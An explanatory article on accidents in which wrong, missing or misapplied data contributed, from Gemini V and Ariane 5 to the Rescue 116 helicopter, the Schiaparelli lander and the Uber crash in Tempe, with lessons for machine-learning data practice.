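# Accidents involving data errors or misused data in safety-related systems, and their lessons for machine learning

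## What a data accident is and how the cases are known

A data accident is an accident to which wrong, missing, outdated or misapplied data contributed. The data can be a number, a chart, a setting or a record that people or machines relied on. Such data has contributed to aircraft attempting to take off from the wrong runway, ships running aground, and patients receiving far more radiation than their doctors intended. These accidents can happen even when the machinery works as designed and the software has no errors.

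Safety engineers had methods for hardware and software well before they had any for data. The Safety-Critical Systems Club is a British professional network of engineers, academics, tool suppliers and regulators who work on systems whose failure can kill. The working group behind its *Data Safety Initiative* first met in January 2013. Its members agreed that existing safety practice and standards did not deal with data sufficiently, and began writing their own guidance. A first draft went out for review in January 2014. The guidance has since grown to three volumes and includes a collection of accidents and incidents from many industries.

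### Basic terms

A safety-related system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include railway signalling, aircraft flight computers and hospital drug-ordering software.

A data error is data that is wrong, missing, inconsistent or out of date for the use made of it. The glossary of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a discrepancy between a value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one. The use matters because a ten-year-old sea chart may be adequate in a classroom but cause a ship to run aground.

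Inappropriate use of data means using data for a purpose or in conditions it was not made for, whether or not the data is sound. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) gives the example of What3Words, an application that identifies any place on Earth with three dictionary words. The Club says the application works as designed, but its designers meant it to help friends meet, and emergency services now use it to locate people in distress, who give the words by voice. Two addresses that differ only in having "stage" or "stages" lie on opposite sides of the River Clyde.

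A contributory factor is something that made an accident more likely or more severe but was not its sole cause. An infant boy died at Advocate Lutheran Hospital in 2010 after someone entered incorrect information into an electronic order for an intravenous drip. The automatic alerts were switched off at the time, and the bag carried the wrong label. The incorrect entry, the disabled alerts and the wrong label were all contributory factors.

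### Gemini V

The 1965 flight of Gemini V, which carried Gordon Cooper and Charles Conrad around the Earth for eight days, illustrates the difference between a hardware fault and a data error because it had both. The hardware fault appeared early in the flight, when the oxygen pressure in the fuel cells, which supplied electricity, began to fall. According to NASA's *The Covered Wagon*, Cooper switched on a heater to raise the pressure but saw on the gauge that it kept dropping.

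The other fault concerned the landing. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the spacecraft's systems behaved correctly during re-entry, but the capsule came down 80 miles short of its intended zone. Time's *Space*, a magazine report from the week of the landing, put the distance at about 90 miles. Analysis after the mission found no failure in the computing equipment, but the computer had used a parameter that set the Earth's rotation at 360 degrees in 24 hours.

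That figure is wrong, though almost everybody would accept it. A day of 24 hours is the time the Sun takes, on average, to return to the same position in the sky. During that day the Earth also moves along its orbit, so it has to turn slightly more than once before the same side faces the Sun again. The extra turn is 360 ÷ 365.24, or about 0.986 degrees. The Earth therefore rotates about 360.986 degrees in 24 hours, so the computer's parameter was a little under 0.3% too low.

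The direction of the miss fits this explanation. Gemini V flew east, and the Earth's rotation carries the landing zone east too. A computer that uses too slow a rotation rate places the zone too far west, so a capsule aiming for the calculated position lands short.

The wrong constant is consistent with a short landing, but the popular version of the story doesn't explain the size of the miss. One day's error of 0.986 degrees amounts to about 68 miles at the equator and about 59 miles at 30 degrees north. Time gives the flight's duration as 190½ hours, or 7.94 days. If the error had built up from launch to splashdown, it would have reached 7.8 degrees, or about 470 to 540 miles. A miss of 80 to 90 miles corresponds to only 1.2 to 1.5 days of drift. Either the computer started its calculation from a position fixed a day or so before re-entry, or something offset most of the error. The Club's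 entry doesn't give a starting point. The crew may have corrected part of the error, since the Saint Louis Science Center (2022) writes that the astronauts had to guide the capsule to splashdown manually because of the fault, although the Club describes a descent that went as planned.

The Science Center also calls the fault a "programming error", which is defensible because somebody had to enter the constant along with the program, but the term suggests the wrong remedy. A reviewer who reads the code line by line will find a correct formula, and a test whose expected answers also assume 360 degrees will pass. NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini V* (1965) compares the re-entry values that the computer transmitted with values reconstructed after the flight. Such a comparison can show whether the computer was working properly, but not that the Earth turns faster than the program assumes.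 To find that error, somebody has to check the constant against the astronomical value.

### What it means to call data a factor

The Safety-Critical Systems Club argues for taking data seriously, but acknowledges in the foreword to its guidance that "strictly speaking, data can neither cause nor prevent harm". It explains under one of the guidance's principles that data is conceptual, and that a hazard arises only when a system uses the data in some context. In its example, the database of an electronic sea chart may hold every rock in the right place, but small features disappear when the display shows a wide area, possibly when the navigator most needs to see them. The 2026 glossary likewise defines a data hazard as a use of data that could lead to harm.

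The argument applies equally to software, which also does nothing until a machine runs it, so the sentence does not set data apart from code. It remains useful as advice to investigators. After finding that the data was wrong, they still need to establish who relied on it, for what purpose, and why nobody noticed.

Data was a factor in an accident if correct data, or proper use of the data, would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Other factors may also have contributed. Showing that data was a factor requires evidence from the accident itself, because an error can be present and make no difference. An outdated chart on the bridge of a grounded ship, for example, contributed to the grounding only if a current chart would have led the crew to act differently.

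The introduction to the Club's accident collection describes cases in which "data is considered to have been a contributory factor", while the overview at the front of the same edition calls data "potentially a causal factor". The more cautious "potentially" suits several entries better.

### The Club's collection

In an early description of the guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club said it had added a list of accidents "to maintain relevance to the real world". By February 2025 the list held 38 entries under 13 domain headings. Thirteen entries concern aviation: nine under civil aviation, three under defence and one under "other". Medicine has six, shipping five (one of them involving a Royal Navy submarine), space four, rail three, policing three and land warfare two. Accountancy, the internet and oil and gas have one each. These figures add up to 39 because What3Words appears under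 both medicine and policing. In February 2026 the Club moved the list to its volume of background material, *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), Volume 3.

Each entry names the data properties that the Club considers lost. A data property is a quality, such as accuracy or completeness, that data must keep for the system to be safe. Volume 1 of the 2026 guidance gives a non-exhaustive list of 24. Many are specialised, such as whether data can be permanently deleted when required. Seven account for most of the entries. The table below defines each one, following Volume 1, and gives the number of entries in the 2025 summary table that name it.

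| Property | Meaning | Entries (of 38) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The data is correct, true and unaltered | 21 | A crew typed "E" for "W" into a flight management system (LOT Flight 282, 2008) |
| Verifiability | Someone can check the data and show it to be correct | 15 | A wrong scanner configuration persisted for 18 months (Cedars-Sinai, 2008) |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | 12 | A spreadsheet dropped Covid-19 test results (England, 2020) |
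| Fidelity | The data matches the real thing it represents | 12 | A rocket carried the settings for a different launch site (Soyuz-2.1b, 2017) |
| Accuracy | The data is close enough to the true value, and detailed enough, for its use | 9 | The Earth's rotation rate (Gemini V, 1965) |
| Timeliness | The data is as up to date as its use requires | 8 | A ship sailed with out-of-date charts (Navigator Scorpio, 2014) |
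| Consistency | All parts of the data follow one convention, such as one set of units | 4 | Two software teams used different units (Mars Climate Orbiter, 1998) |

The properties overlap considerably. More than half of the entries list integrity, which is defined to cover almost anything that can be wrong with a value. The properties work well as prompts, because an engineer who goes through them one by one will think of failures that they would not think of by asking only "is the data good?" They are less precise for classifying accidents, and two competent people could well code the same case differently.

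### Limits of the collection

The Safety-Critical Systems Club says that it selected the entries "arbitrarily", does not claim to be exhaustive, and took its references at face value without verifying them independently. It wrote the entries from a data perspective to show that data deserves equal footing with software, hardware and human factors. The collection can show that a certain kind of failure has happened, but nobody can compute a failure rate from it because it does not count the systems in operation or the data errors that staff caught in time. The large share of aviation cases may reflect how thoroughly the authorities investigate air accidents as much as how often aviation data goes wrong. For any single accident, the official investigation report is more authoritative, and the entry is best used to find that report.

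Some entries also rest on incomplete findings. In February 2025, the row for an Irish rescue helicopter that crashed in 2017, killing four people, still described the investigation as continuing and mentioned "possible issues" with terrain and obstacle databases. It nevertheless listed fidelity, completeness and accuracy as the properties lost.

Other entries fit the category less well. The oldest is the battle of Agincourt in 1415, where French commanders underestimated the English longbow, probably because they judged it by their experience of crossbows. The Club lists five lost properties and suggests that the French either applied knowledge of one weapon to another or failed to keep their knowledge up to date. Both explanations depend on a very wide sense of "data". The 2026 glossary allows this by quoting a dictionary definition that includes anything "assumed as fact", but Agincourt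 involved no engineered system for the data to enter.

The entry on log4j is doubtful for a different reason. Although data played a part, the entry describes a security flaw and the damage that might follow, and reports no injury or accident. Log4j is a widely used software component that records events on a server. In December 2021 it became known that log4j by default interpreted the text it recorded, so an attacker could type commands into an ordinary form field and the server would carry them out. The Safety-Critical Systems Club acknowledges in Volume 1 that its examples sometimes go beyond physical harm, as with the Post Office Horizon accounting system, which harmed people through false prosecutions.

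### The machine learning pipeline

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote, so data determines what a machine learning system does as well as being what it works on. Systems that detect tumours in medical images, which the Club's foreword mentions, can illustrate the steps.

The developers first gather training data, in this case a large number of images. Doctors label each image "tumour" or "no tumour", which is the answer the model should learn to give. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many millions of them, in small steps that bring the model's answers closer to the labels. The developers keep some labelled images out of training as a test set, and use the model's score on them to estimate how well it will perform. If the score is good enough, a hospital installs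 the model, which is then called a deployed model. From then on it receives live inputs, which are images from new patients that nobody has labelled yet.

Data errors can enter at each of these steps. The Safety-Critical Systems Club lists bias, omission and poisoning (the deliberate planting of harmful examples) as problems with training data. Live inputs cause other problems, for example when a hospital buys a scanner whose images look different from those in the training data.

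A test set may not reveal an error that it shares with the training data. Suppose the doctors who label the images habitually overlook one type of tumour, which occurs in 50 of 1,000 test images. A model that has learned their habit perfectly will score 100% but miss the tumour in all 50 patients. A better model that finds those tumours will score 95%. Correcting the error also takes more work than it did in 1965, when an engineer could look up the Earth's rotation rate and replace that one parameter. A trained model does not store the doctors' habit in a single entry, so the developers have to correct the labels and train the model again.

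### Three kinds of evidence

Discussions of data accidents tend to mix evidence of very different weight, especially when they draw lessons for machine learning.

In the strongest cases, a record connects data with death, injury or damage. At Fort Drum in the United States in 2002, moving an artillery site led to targeting errors, and shells fell more than a mile from their target. Two soldiers died and 13 were injured.

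A documented fault with no known harm is weaker evidence. At Cootamundra in Australia in 2009, an error in the design of a signalling system forced a passenger train to brake unexpectedly, and it stopped five metres short of a goods train. Gemini V is another such case, since helicopters picked up both astronauts safe and well. These cases establish that an error got past the people and checks that should have stopped it, but how bad the outcome could have been is a matter of judgement.

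Analogy is the weakest of the three, although much of the advice to machine learning developers depends on it. The comparison between the Gemini V parameter and the overlooked tumours is an analogy, since in both cases a system will pass a test that contains the same mistake as the system. This is a good reason to have a second group of doctors label part of the test set without seeing the first group's labels, but it is not evidence that a medical model in use has missed tumours in this way. Finding that out would require comparing the model's answers with what later happened to the patients.

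## Deciding what the data may be used for

The first step is to write down the data's intended use, the conditions in which the data is good enough for that use, and the decisions that nobody may base on it. For example, a map of mobile phone coverage may be adequate for choosing where to build a mast, but an employer should not rely on it to promise a lone worker that an emergency call will connect.

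In its 2026 guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club makes deciding what the data may be used for the first objective. The Club asks for a written description of the system and its intended use, with an estimate of the risk from the data. Later checks depend on that description. The 2026 edition adds a principle that developers must repeat this work whenever the system or data is changed, reused or repurposed, and an objective to monitor how people use the system. Monitoring matters because people can start using a system in a new way without anyone having decided that they should, as happened on the ferry Pride of Canterbury because of where the screens were placed.

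### Pride of Canterbury

On 31 January 2008, the ferry Pride of Canterbury was carrying 275 passengers from Calais to Dover when high winds closed the port. The crew waited in the Downs, a partly sheltered area off the coast of Kent, steaming slowly up and down for more than four hours. Shortly before 12:51, the ferry struck a charted wreck. Nobody was hurt, but the ferry lost its port propeller hub and about a metre of the shaft.

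The officers were navigating by eye and by an electronic chart system. Such a system may legally replace paper charts only if it uses official chart data, it has a backup and trained operators, and the ship's flag state approves it. According to the *Report on the investigation into the grounding of Pride of Canterbury* (2009), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, the equipment was capable enough and held official charts. P&O Ferries had no approval for it because the company intended it only as an aid, with paper charts as the main means of navigation.

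The paper chart showed the wreck clearly, but the officers plotted the ship's position on it only occasionally. On the screen they noticed a shallow patch but missed the wreck lying on it, although the chart data was sound. In its synopsis, MAIB attributes this to the user settings, which would have kept the wreck off the display, but its analysis is less definite. One relevant setting is the safety contour, the depth line that the system treats as the edge of safe water. If an operator sets it at an unsuitable depth and also sets the display of obstructions wrongly, an underwater hazard may not show clearly enough to alert anyone. MAIB thought it equally possible that the wreck was on the screen and the officers misread its symbol, which can differ from the one on paper charts.

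P&O's fleet regulations already stated the permitted use, but four screens stood in prominent positions on the bridge, and MAIB concluded that their placement encouraged officers to treat the system as their main chart. None of the officers on watch had taken general training in electronic charts, and only the master had attended the manufacturer's course. The lack of a passage plan for waiting off a closed port also contributed, as did telephone calls and a fire alarm, set off by a lorry's exhaust, which distracted the crew just before the last turn.

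MAIB lists two other ships that ran aground in 2008 with fully approved systems, so approval alone would not have been enough. On one, investigators believed that the crew had set the depth contours inappropriately, and on the other nobody had carried out the system's safety checks. But approval would have required training, because the British authorities approve a system only after all its users have had training. After the accident, P&O issued a directive on the status of electronic charts, increased training and wrote plans for waiting off Calais and Dover.

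### The Irish rescue helicopter

Shortly after midnight on 14 March 2017, an Irish Coast Guard helicopter was flying 200 feet above the sea when it hit Black Rock, an island that rises to 282 feet and lies nine nautical miles west of the helicopter's refuelling stop at Blacksod. All four crew members died.

The helicopter carried a terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with stored maps of terrain and obstacles and sounds an alert if they conflict. It can also show the pilots a picture of the surroundings. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit confirmed in its final report, *Sikorsky S-92A, EI-ICR Black Rock, Co. Mayo, Ireland 14 March 2017* (2021), that the system's databases contained neither the island nor its lighthouse. In the flight manual, which the report quotes, the manufacturer told crews not to base navigation on the system and warned that its data might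 be too inaccurate for planning routes around terrain.

Parsons (2021), in *Pilots complained of obstacles years before fatal Irish Coast Guard S-92 crash*, recounts that during the descent the commander asked the co-pilot to confirm from the system that the way ahead was free of obstacles. The co-pilot answered that it was clear for ten miles. The exchange shows how hard it is to apply a broad rule such as "for awareness only". An incomplete database can support the conclusion that an obstacle is ahead, but not that the way is clear, because an empty screen may mean either open water or an island missing from the data. A statement of permitted use should distinguish between these two uses.

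It is less certain that a complete database would have triggered a useful alert. The crew had selected a low-altitude mode, which shortens the distance at which the system warns of stored obstacles. According to the manual that AAIU quotes, the area the system searches ahead in that mode shrinks below 100 knots and disappears at 70. The helicopter was flying at 77 knots, so the alert might have come late or not at all. A stronger reason to call the missing data a contributory factor is that, with complete data, the island could have appeared on the picture when the co-pilot checked.

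The database was also being used where errors were less likely to be noticed. Terrain warning systems began on large airliners. AAIU points out that many airlines use the same airports, so somebody is likely to notice and report a mistake near a runway. CHC Ireland, the company that flew the rescue helicopters, was the only user of its own low-level routes. In an email of 26 June 2013, one of its pilots warned colleagues that the lighthouse, an "obvious hazard", did not appear on the system. The Irish Times' *Concerns raised about warning system years before Rescue 116 crash* reports that this warning "was not acted on". Two days after the email, a pilot told the manufacturer that a few islands and lighthouses were missing. The manufacturer opened an inquiry and closed it in 2015 without action, Parsons reports. CHC told investigators that staff should have reported Black Rock through its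 internal safety system.

Other equipment on board came with similar prohibitions. The makers of the weather radar warned against relying on it to avoid collisions. CHC's own manual required a radar working in "approved navigation modes" for descents over water at night, but when the AAIU asked which modes those were, the company answered that there were none. The flight manual also prohibited navigating by the infrared camera. The winchman nevertheless saw the island through this camera and told the pilots to turn when it was about 1,800 feet away, which left roughly 14 seconds at 77 knots.

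The crew therefore had several aids that they were not supposed to navigate by, and they apparently trusted the company's prepared route to Blacksod. Both pilots had reviewed the route, but neither had noticed Black Rock. The investigators thought each pilot probably believed the route itself would keep the helicopter clear of terrain.

Short retellings overstate the missing island's role in the accident. The summary in *S92, manoeuvring, near Black Rock Western Ireland, 2017* attributes the accident to the crew's lack of terrain awareness, against a background of inadequate safety management and ineffective oversight. AIN's *Bad Night At Black Rock* (2022) reports that the AAIU stressed the design of route guides and the positioning of waypoints, as well as the correction of errors in warning and charting systems.

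### What3words

Chris Sheldrick, who organised live music events, co-founded What3words because bands and equipment kept failing to reach their venues. The company launched it in 2013 as a general addressing system, which is a broader purpose than the Safety-Critical Systems Club gives. Rescue services adopted it later, and an address error that might delay a concert can send a rescue team to the wrong valley.

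The design makes such errors hard to detect from the address alone. Each address identifies a three-metre square, and the Earth's surface holds about 57 trillion of them. The English version uses about 40,000 words, which give 64 trillion ordered combinations of three. Nearly nine in ten combinations are therefore real addresses, so if a call handler mishears one word as another from the list, the result will usually be a valid address somewhere else.

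In 2021 Mountain Rescue England and Wales, which represents volunteer rescue teams, told the BBC that its teams had received 45 wrong What3words locations in about a year. The company replied that human error is possible with any tool of this kind. The reply is fair, since the figure comes without the number of correct locations or the error rate for grid references, and it does not establish that anyone came to harm. But a rescue service also needs to know how easily its staff will notice a mistake. The company says it places similar addresses far apart so that a mistake looks implausible, but a Glasgow call handler could easily miss a mix-up between the pair of nearly identical addresses on opposite banks of the Clyde. A sensible rule would allow the three words as one source of a caller's position, and require a landmark or the phone's own coordinates before a team sets out.

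### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, and the four scientific satellites it carried were lost. The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion. Engineers had reused the system's software from Ariane 4.

One calculation converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number never came near that limit. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. The calculation was useful only for aligning the system before launch, but it continued after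 lift-off to meet an old Ariane 4 requirement.

Ariane 5 is best classed as a failure of software reuse in which missing data played a part. The velocity value that caused the overflow was correct, but the board found that the requirements for the unit left out Ariane 5's trajectory data. That data was missing from the specification, not from the running system. Data was also misused after the unit failed, when the main computer read the unit's diagnostic pattern as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles hard over. The accident is relevant here because the software was fit for use only within a certain range of velocities, and nobody checked the new rocket against that range.

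An analogous failure in machine learning may be harder to notice. The Ariane software stopped when a number was too large, but a trained model will usually return an ordinary-looking answer for an input far outside its training data, unless its developers have added a check on the range.

### A health score that predicted cost

In these accidents, people used data or software outside the conditions it suited. A machine learning system can also go wrong within its normal conditions if its developers train it to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) documents such a case, involving a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care, such as additional nurses and appointments. The score used a patient's insurance claims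 from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. It did not use race as an input.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated admitting sicker Black patients ahead of healthier White ones until the gap closed, the proportion of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

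The score nevertheless predicted costs well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

More accurate data would not have helped. Suppose that a patient's cost equals their need for care multiplied by their access to it, and that one group receives $80 of care where another with the same need receives $100. A patient in the first group must then have 25% more need to reach the same predicted cost, since 1 ÷ 0.8 is 1.25. This gap remains even if every claim in the database is correct and the model predicts cost perfectly. Accurate data can still be wrong for a decision if what it measures differs from what the decision is about, and differs more for some people than for others.

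The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data. Changing the target from total cost to the number of active chronic conditions raised the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

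The study is strong evidence of a fault. It shows which patients were passed over because of their scores, but it did not track how many became more ill as a result, so the harm is probable but nobody has measured it.

News reports identified the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the score in October 2019. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which Obermeyer and another group of colleagues published in 2021, advises organisations to write down each algorithm's ideal target beside its actual target, and then test the difference. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through decision tools in patient care. It required health organisations to look for tools whose inputs measure characteristics such as race, sex or age. Checking inputs is a reasonable start, but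 an organisation that checked only inputs could miss a fault in the target.

### A worked statement of permitted use

Machine learning developers already have a format for recording such decisions. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, including whether there are tasks it should not be used for. The statement below applies this idea to an invented dataset of insurance claims.

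| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contents | Claims for 50,000 adult patients of one hospital group, 2023 to 2025 |
| Original purpose | Billing insurers |
| Permitted use | Forecasting the group's total spending in the following year |
| Conditions | Patients had insurance for the whole year; billing codes have not changed since 2025 |
| Decisions it must not support | Choosing patients for extra care; judging how ill a patient is |
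| Reason | Claims record the care that patients received, so a patient who could not reach a doctor looks healthy |
| What to use instead | Diagnoses and test results, with a nurse's assessment for patients who have few records |
| Before any reuse | The data owner names the new decision, compares the actual target with the ideal one, and tests the difference for each major group of patients |
| Monitoring | Once a year the data owner lists every report and model that draws on the data |

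The entry on what to use instead is easy to leave out. The Irish crew had plenty of prohibitions, but people who are told only what not to use have to find their own alternative. The review before reuse should also consider consequences, because the same reading can do more harm in a new use, as it did when Boeing allowed the reading from a single sensor to trigger commands that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX.

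Such a statement could well have prevented the fault in the health score. Its developers would have had to write "cost" as the actual target and "need for care" as the ideal one, and hospital records were enough to show that the two differed. The statement could also have saved Ariane 5 if somebody had compared the stated range of velocities with the new trajectory. It would help only partly with What3words, because a rescue service can require a second source for every location but cannot stop a frightened caller from mispronouncing a word.

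Another written rule would probably not have kept Pride of Canterbury from running aground, since P&O already had one and the officers worked around it. Training might have prevented the grounding, and so might a passage plan drawn on the electronic system, whose safety check would have automatically highlighted dangers along the route. For the helicopter crew, another warning about the terrain database would have repeated what was already in the manuals. A note in the route guide on whether the route kept crews clear of terrain at 200 feet would have been more useful.

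## Collecting and labelling data that matches the world

Once an organisation knows which decisions its data will support, it has to gather data that suits those decisions. The developers of a system that recognises pedestrians must choose what to measure and which conditions to cover, such as darkness, rain and people who cross the road away from crossings. They also decide who labels the images, under what rules, and how much of the data can come from simulation. Mistakes in these choices are hard to find later, because the test set usually has the same flaws as the training data.

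Coverage is the extent to which the examples include the conditions the system will meet. Even a very large collection can have poor coverage. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones that learned to fly a course by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed them. More practice on the old track would not have helped, because the drones lacked experience of other tracks.

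### Schiaparelli and simulated data

Engineers cannot record a thousand real Mars landings, so they rely on simulation. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched the Schiaparelli lander in March 2016 to test its landing technology before a later mission. On 19 October the lander entered the Martian atmosphere and opened its parachute normally at 12 kilometres' altitude and 1,730 kilometres an hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). It then began to rotate faster than its designers had expected. New Atlas reports that the rotation saturated the inertial measurement unit, the sensor that tracked it, which means that for about a second the rotation exceeded the range the sensor could measure.

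A brief saturation can cause a lasting error because a guidance system works out a craft's orientation by adding up its rotation over time. If the software keeps counting a maximum reading of 100 degrees a second for one second after the craft has stopped spinning, its estimate of the orientation will be 100 degrees out until something corrects it. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* confirms that the saturation led to a large error in the lander's estimated orientation.

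The radar that measured the distance to the ground worked correctly. To turn that distance into a height, the software has to allow for the angle of the beam by multiplying the distance by the cosine of the tilt, which is negative between 90 and 180 degrees. With an illustrative calculated tilt of 120 degrees, a lander 3.7 kilometres up would get a height of minus 1.85 kilometres. Sky & Telescope reports that Schiaparelli's software did place the lander below ground level when it was still 3.7 kilometres up. *Schiaparelli investigation update; crash site in color from HiRISE* (Lakdawalla, 2016) explains that the lander behaved as if it had already landed. The thrusters switched off, and it hit the ground at about 150 metres a second (BBC News, *Schiaparelli*).

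Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* lists the four root causes that the inquiry board named. The first was that the engineers had not modelled the parachute's motion conservatively enough, so they expected much gentler motion than occurred. The others were poor handling of the saturated readings, weak provision for detecting faults and recovering from them, and shortcomings in managing subcontractors and accepting hardware. BBC News says that the saturation limit was too high, but the board's wording, which the blog West East Space reproduces, refers to the "persistence time" of the saturation flag, meaning how long the system goes on treating a reading as saturated. Anyone drawing lessons from the accident should use the board's version, because the two accounts imply different repairs.

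Both the data and the design were at fault. The simulated descents did not match the real one, but the BBC reported that investigators believed the lander could still have touched down safely if other checks had been in place. An obvious candidate is a check for negative altitude during the parachute descent.

The lesson from Schiaparelli for simulated training data is an analogy, because the lander did not learn from its simulations as a machine learning model would. A simulator produces only the conditions that its designers allow for. If it leaves out hard swings of the parachute, a model could train on a million simulated descents without ever encountering one. If the test descents came from the same simulator, the model could still pass all of them. Developers can reduce this risk by varying the simulator's settings well beyond their best estimates and by keeping some real recordings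 for testing.

A successful trial is not enough to validate the simulator either. Wall's *European Mars Lander Crashed Due to Data Glitch, ESA Concludes* quotes ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, as saying that if the saturation had not occurred and the landing had succeeded, ESA would probably not have found the other weak spots. Those weak spots included the computer models of the parachute.

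### The trawler Karen

On 15 April 2015, the trawler Karen was towing a prawn net at 2.8 knots in the Irish Sea when a submerged Royal Navy submarine caught its fishing gear. The submarine dragged the trawler backwards at about seven knots and pulled its stern under water. After around 30 seconds, one of the steel towing cables broke and the trawler came free. The four crew were unhurt, but the boat suffered structural damage. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the stern trawler Karen* (2016), it would inevitably have capsized if the cable had held.

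The submarine's crew had detected Karen about nine minutes earlier and wrongly classified it as a small merchant ship, mainly because they heard no trawl noise, the sound of nets and cables moving through the water.

The crew overestimated how far away the trawler was. A crew listening passively from a deep submarine can tell the direction of a sound but not its distance, so they estimate the distance from how quickly the direction changes, using a plausible speed for the type of ship. A slow ship nearby and a fast one far away can produce the same change. In the simplest case, where the submarine is stationary and the ship crosses at right angles to the line of sight, distance equals speed divided by the rate at which the direction changes. Assuming 10 knots instead of 2.8 would then make the ship seem 3.6 times as far away as it is. The real calculation was more complicated because the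 submarine was moving, but in MAIB's reconstruction, a ship at a typical merchant speed would likewise be farther away than Karen was.

The label also determined which safety rule applied. A submarine at a safe depth can pass under any merchant ship, so the crew saw no danger in getting close to one. But Navy guidance required them to stay at least 4,000 yards from anything that might be a fishing vessel, and to return to periscope depth if they could not.

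Knowing what vessels were usually in the area would have given the sonar operators strong reason to doubt the merchant label. Tracking data for the half-hour before the accident showed 40 fishing vessels, seven merchant ships including a ferry, and one research vessel. A separate monitoring system identified another 21 fishing vessels, so 61 of the 69 vessels were fishing vessels. Suppose louder ships had drowned out the trawl noise from half of the trawlers. The operators would then have heard no trawl noise from about 30 trawlers and the eight other vessels, so a contact without trawl noise would still have been a trawler nearly four times out of five. The tracking signals do not reach a deep submarine, but the Navy's review found that the controllers ashore could have passed on regular updates.

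The review also found that the crew's training had probably led them to expect trawl noise from every vessel that was fishing. An earlier accident had given the Navy reason to doubt this. In 1990 the submarine HMS Trenchant caught the nets of the trawler Antares and sank it, killing all four crew, after the absence of trawl noise had led the submarine's crew to the same wrong assumption. After that accident the Navy wrote its code of practice on avoiding fishing vessels, but the guidance for submarine crews still depended largely on identifying such vessels correctly.

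The wrong label was only part of the explanation. In a statement reported by Practical Boat Owner, the Chief Inspector of Marine Accidents blamed insufficient passage planning and a failure to follow the guidance. MAIB concluded that the submarine was travelling too fast through a crowded fishing ground for its crew to analyse each contact properly. The Navy refused MAIB access to the crew, and MAIB did not have enough evidence to determine every cause.

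The accident is a close analogy for labelling training data. Annotators also work quickly, from partial evidence, and with rules of thumb learned in training. A rule of the form "no sign of X, so not X" is safe only if X nearly always leaves a sign. Annotators need a way to mark a case as uncertain, and the system's designers have to decide how it should treat those cases. The Navy's review concluded that the crew should have treated Karen as a fishing vessel because they were too deep to check by sight. Uncertain cases should likewise default to the label that demands more caution.

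### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

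The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept tracking her, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It gave an object of unknown type no goal and assumed that it was standing still.

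| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
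| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road throughout, but the system did not predict that she would be even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact. It then planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and by then the car could neither steer around her as planned nor stop in time. The system next delayed braking for one second, as its designers intended, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It then began to slow the car only gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

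When the system first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and its recorded speed was just under 20 metres a second. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate smoothly. Within those limits the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that point, though late, would have let it stop just in time.

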